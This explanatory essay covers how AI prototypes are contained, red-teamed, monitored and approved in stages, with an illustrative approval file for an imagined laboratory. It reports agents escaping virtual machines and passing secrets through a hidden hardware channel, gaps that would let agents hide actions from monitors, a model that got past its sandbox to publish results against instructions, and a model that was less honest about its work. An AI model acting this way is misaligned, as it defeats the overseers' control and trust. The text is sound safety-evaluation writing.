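Tests check only some of what a program might do, whereas a formal proof covers every case that fits its assumptions. The best-known example for an operating system is seL4. Gerwin Klein and colleagues described the original proof in *seL4: Formal Verification of an OS Kernel* (2009). They wrote a mathematical specification of what the kernel should do and proved that about 8,700 lines of C code always follow it. The work took around 20 person-years and uncovered 144 bugs in the C code. Earlier use and testing had found 16.

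The proof assumed that the compiler, the hardware, the start-up code and about 600 lines of assembly were correct. For some processors, later work removed the need to trust the compiler and proved that seL4 can keep programs from passing information to each other. That second result doesn't cover information passed through timing, for example when one program deliberately slows another down. The proofs also assume that untrusted devices can't write directly to memory, although accelerators and network cards normally do.

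A testbed could use seL4 for a small supervisor that passes or refuses commands. Staff would then need to check each assumption behind the kernel's proof by other means. Running the supervisor on its own processor would remove many of the shared parts needed to send messages through timing. The proof would still not show whether the supervisor's rules were right.

### OpenAI's attack on its own barriers

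Nobody has proved a system as large as OpenAI's training environment correct, so OpenAI had teams of its own most capable agents attack it. The company's standard was that the barrier should hold "even when agents make sustained, sophisticated attempts to breach it", as EdexLive quotes from the October post.

Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI's isolated red-team AI agents built a hidden CPU cache channel* (2026) describes tests in which agents had to reach the live internet, cross an internal security boundary, or communicate with agents they were supposed to be isolated from. They worked on purpose-built, isolated copies of OpenAI's research systems and used "hundreds of billions of tokens", the fragments of text that models read and write. OpenAI gave them source code, configuration details and notes on possible weaknesses, so they knew more than an agent in training normally would. In some tests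 they started with full control of a host machine, to show whether the outer barriers would hold if the inner ones failed.

The agents found previously unknown flaws in open-source software and configuration mistakes in OpenAI's own services. They escaped from virtual machines, moved between systems and reached the internet, according to a statement in The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. Agents in separate virtual machines also exchanged test secrets through shared hardware, without any network link. According to Tom's Hardware, OpenAI had usually pointed the agents to the channel or told them how to use it, and most such channels are slow. These results show that the channels exist, but are weaker evidence that an agent would find one unprompted.

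An air gap would have blocked the routes to the internet, but two copies of a model on the same rack could still have exchanged messages through shared hardware. A laboratory that needs its copies to be independent, for example because one checks another's work, should run them on separate machines.

OpenAI patched software, tightened network restrictions and reported flaws to the maintainers of the affected programs. It also extended its monitoring to look for agents trying to coordinate. For the September gap, it added blocks in two independent layers and decided not to resume training that model, as Diario TI's *OpenAI aísla de Internet el entrenamiento de sus modelos más avanzados* (2026) reports. One flaw was in Brotli, a widely used data-compression program. Its developers had fixed the underlying error in February without knowing it was a security problem, but they released no new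 version until October, so even the latest release had the flaw in the meantime.

OpenAI resumed training on 1 October, 11 days after the pause began. According to its statement in The Tribune, the tests had found no route to the internet that was both easy for agents to use and possible to hide from the monitors. There may still be routes that are difficult to use, or easy ones that the monitors would detect. The decision to resume therefore depended partly on the monitors and the automatic shutdown, both of which OpenAI says it had improved.

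Diario TI also reports that the agents found fewer flaws as the campaign went on. The repairs may have been working, or the agents may have been running out of new attacks to try. OpenAI expects future models to find currently unknown flaws. Testing with a new attacker that uses a different approach would help distinguish between these explanations.

OpenAI built the barriers, chose the attackers, judged the repairs and decided when to resume. Public records of flaws such as the one in Brotli confirm part of its account, but as Diario TI points out, they can't show how well the whole system works. The campaign is still good evidence that the earlier barriers had serious weaknesses, because a company has little reason to invent them, but it is weaker evidence that the repaired barriers are strong enough.

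### What outside inspectors can add

The AI safety nonprofits METR and Redwood Research tested OpenAI's internal monitoring between 21 July and 11 August. They found a flaw that agents could have used to hide hundreds of their actions, according to The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI’s AI monitoring system in pilot review*. They also found two settings that could turn off monitoring for new agents, and estimated that only 75% to 94% of the internal agent traffic they examined was eligible for monitoring, according to CNA's *AI safety group METR finds flaws in OpenAI’s internal monitoring system*.

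If violations were spread evenly over that traffic, even a monitor that caught every violation it covered would have missed between 6% and 25% of them. A laboratory with 75% coverage would need about 3,990 clean runs instead of 2,995 to reach the same conclusion. The share missed could be much larger if agents were more likely to break limits in unmonitored traffic.

OpenAI was already expanding the system during the review and says it has since patched every flaw that affected its production safeguards. Neither organisation has verified this. According to Business Today, the newer system uses probes to look for suspicious patterns inside the model, other models to read its reasoning and actions, and investigating agents that can review a whole transcript. Adding layers makes a monitor less likely to misjudge what it sees, but doesn't help if an agent's activity never reaches the monitoring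 system.

The terms of an inspection affect how much it can show. METR and Redwood each sent one researcher. OpenAI accompanied both researchers on site and required them to use its devices. OpenAI received a 61-page report, but the public got only a broad summary, from which OpenAI could remove sensitive information. The inspectors could not independently say what it had removed.

The August investigation of the Hugging Face attack was more open. Wijk and colleagues stated that OpenAI had removed nothing important to their conclusions, except where they noted it. They took no payment but accepted free use of OpenAI's models, worth about $400,000. They had planned to spend two days on site, but after they pointed out gaps in their data, OpenAI invited them back and provided a fuller set of transcripts.

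A small laboratory can agree on better terms with its inspector before testing starts. The inspector should choose some of the tests, see the raw logs, check the repairs, and be free to publish any disagreement with the laboratory's decision. The public report can omit secret details as long as the inspector can say that something important is missing. Such inspections are still unusual. Business Standard's *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations* reported in November that the companies developing the models still do much of the testing internally.

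### Putting the evidence into a safety case

A safety case combines the results of barrier checks, fault tests and inspections into one argument. It starts with a main claim, such as "this model is safe enough to use on the internal network", and divides it into smaller claims until each one rests on evidence that somebody can check. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) stresses that the argument applies to a given context, so a case for running a model in a sealed room can't justify connecting it to a network.

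Safety cases come from older industries. In Britain, offshore oil operators have had to write them since the inquiry into the 1988 Piper Alpha platform fire, which killed 167 people. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) argues that AI developers should also be able to explain why their systems are safe enough to develop or deploy. The development stage matters for a testbed because OpenAI's agents did most of their damage before release.

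A safety case can also become paperwork that confirms what everybody already believes. In 2006 a British Nimrod surveillance aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan, killing all 14 people on board. The official review by Charles Haddon-Cave (2009) found that the aircraft's safety case had missed the danger. The people preparing it had assumed the Nimrod was safe because it had flown successfully for more than 30 years, so they looked less carefully for the fault.

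OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September 2026, says developers should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. (Reinforcement learning trains a model by rewarding successful attempts.) Ideally these would be full safety cases, but OpenAI calls that an "aspirational north star". It doubts safety cases for AI can yet be as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power, because each new level of ability brings new and complicated behaviour.

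The guidelines cover technical safeguards, working practices and the investigation of incidents. According to The Indian Express, they advise developers to attack their sandboxes repeatedly with models from the same training run, so that the attackers are as capable as the model the sandbox must contain. Developers should also track how often a model recognises that it is being tested, and set a rate that blocks further progress. The programs that grade a model's work should not see its written reasoning, because a model rewarded for harmless-looking reasoning may learn to hide its plans.

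In *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, the blogger thezvi doubted that the guidelines would be enough, but thought that following them fully would put the industry "miles ahead" of its current practice. Both judgements seem fair. The September run also had a safety case, but its central assumption about internet access was false. Writing down an assumption helps only if somebody tests it and knows what to do when it fails.

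The guidelines also cover only training, not when a model may leave the testbed. OpenAI's November post comes closer to covering this. It divides a model's life into research, use by employees and external release, and requires a safety review before a model moves to the next stage. As a model advances, OpenAI relies less on sandboxing and more on the model's good behaviour. Its internal safety advisers may review the decisions, overseen by a board committee. This makes the final decision somewhat independent of the developers, though everyone involved works for or oversees OpenAI.

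### From the testbed to real use

A prototype that behaves well offline has never had a live connection to misuse, and the 2,995 clean tasks in the imagined laboratory provide no evidence about situations that never arose in them. If the model moves to the company network, it will be able to message employees, who may ask for things the test's designers never considered or paste in a document that contains an attacker's hidden instructions. A model with a payment account could lose real money. Real customers also don't become angry or confused in quite the same way as simulated ones.

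Long tasks can also cause problems. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model built to work for very long periods. It passed OpenAI's existing tests and moved to limited use inside the company, where it behaved in ways the tests had not revealed. In one case, OpenAI told it to post its results only on an internal messaging service, but the task's instructions asked for a public submission. Earlier models had given up, but this one spent an hour finding a way past its sandbox and published the results.

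OpenAI found that its models retained instructions less well over long runs, a problem that short tests would not show. It paused the model, trained it to retain instructions better, and added a monitor that evaluates whole sequences of actions. OpenAI then replayed a small set of the situations in which the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the misbehaviour, and OpenAI judged everything they missed as low severity. It restored limited access and reported no serious evasion in the following weeks.

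Limited use clearly revealed problems that testing had missed. The evidence that the repair works is less certain, because a replay tests only the kinds of failure that have already happened. OpenAI published its account on 20 July, the same day its staff linked their own agents to the attack on Hugging Face. That attack came from hacking tests rather than this internal use, so it doesn't contradict the account. But it shows that a company can report no serious incidents in one part of its work before it has discovered one in another.

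A laboratory can narrow the gap between testing and real use by making its tests as long as the real tasks and adding one new condition at a time. It might first let employees write requests that staff carry into the room, then give the model read-only access to live data, and later let it make changes. If a problem appears, staff will know which new condition probably caused it.

### One decision or several small ones

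Approving a prototype in stages limits the number of violations if it is less safe than tests suggested, though a single pass-or-fail decision is simpler. Suppose a prototype breaks a limit in 1% of its runs at the next stage, and staff catch half of the violations. If they approve 10,000 runs and review the results only at the end, they should expect 100 violations. If they approve 100 runs, then 1,000, then the remaining 8,900, and stop after any stage in which they catch a violation, they should expect about seven. Staff have only a 39% chance of catching a violation in the first stage, but they will almost always catch one in the second.

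OpenAI used this approach for training in August, when it kept its largest planned run on hold while it ran smaller ones to study the model's behaviour and check its safeguards, according to Campus Technology's *OpenAI Pumps Brakes on Frontier AI Training After Hugging Face Breach* (2026). At a later gate, OpenAI cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, partly because it was less honest with users than its predecessor about what it had done, according to a Wall Street Journal report quoted by thezvi. The model also tended to push ahead without asking permission. Comparing a model with its predecessor is a useful test because staff can see that something has become worse without agreeing on a perfect score.

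Granting access in small steps helps only if staff can reverse them. Staff can cancel a password, but they can't take back a secret the model has already published. Before each step, they should practise undoing it and measure how long that takes. Small steps also offer little protection against a prototype that waits for full access before it misbehaves, so the last stage still needs limits on the harm the model can do.

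A team may also reach full release without anyone deciding that it is safe, because each step looks minor compared with the one before. Before each step, staff should therefore write down what result would stop it.

### An advancement file for the imagined laboratory

The staff want to give their repair model read-only access to the company's live code, on an internal network with no route to the internet, for 150 closely supervised tasks. Their file might contain:

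| Claim | Evidence | Remaining doubt | Result that stops the move |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model rarely breaks a limit | 2,995 clean tasks, 300 of them with a planted opportunity | It may recognise the planted ones | Any attempt to change the logs, or a higher violation rate in the more realistic tasks |
| The barrier was closed | A check before and after every task, and a search for radios | A gap may have opened and closed during a task | Any connection that staff can't explain |
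| The barrier resists attack | Two weeks of attempts by an outside team with full plans | The model may find flaws that the team missed | Any open route, even a difficult one |
| Staff would have noticed a violation | 50 planted violations, all caught, and the fault tests | Real violations may look different | One missed violation, or any task with an incomplete log |
| Staff can stop the model | A switch test at full load, and a drill at night | Somebody may hesitate in a real emergency | The rack stays on, or the drill takes more than two minutes |
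| The next stage limits the harm | Read-only access, and a password that expires daily | Employees may follow bad advice from the model | The model can change any live file, or staff can't cancel its access within a minute |

Suppose every row looks good until the last fault test. When an engineer fills the log disk, the supervisor keeps approving commands but records nothing. The staff then find that the disk was also full during 400 of the 2,995 tasks. Those tasks no longer count as clean because nobody knows what happened in them, so the prototype stays in isolation.

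Repairing the supervisor takes an afternoon. The staff then have to find out why the disk filled up, since the model might have filled it on purpose. If they trace the problem to a program that saves unusually large files, and other records show nothing suspicious, they can repeat the 400 tasks, which takes a little over eight days with 20 copies of the model running. They also have to repeat the planted violations and the fault tests, because the supervisor has changed. If the model did fill the disk to hide something, repeating the tasks would not be enough, and the file should record a violation.

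Someone outside the development team should make the final decision and sign the file. The approval should cover only these 150 tasks, on this network, with this version of the model. When the tasks are finished, the model goes back to the room unless the staff have written a new file for the next step.
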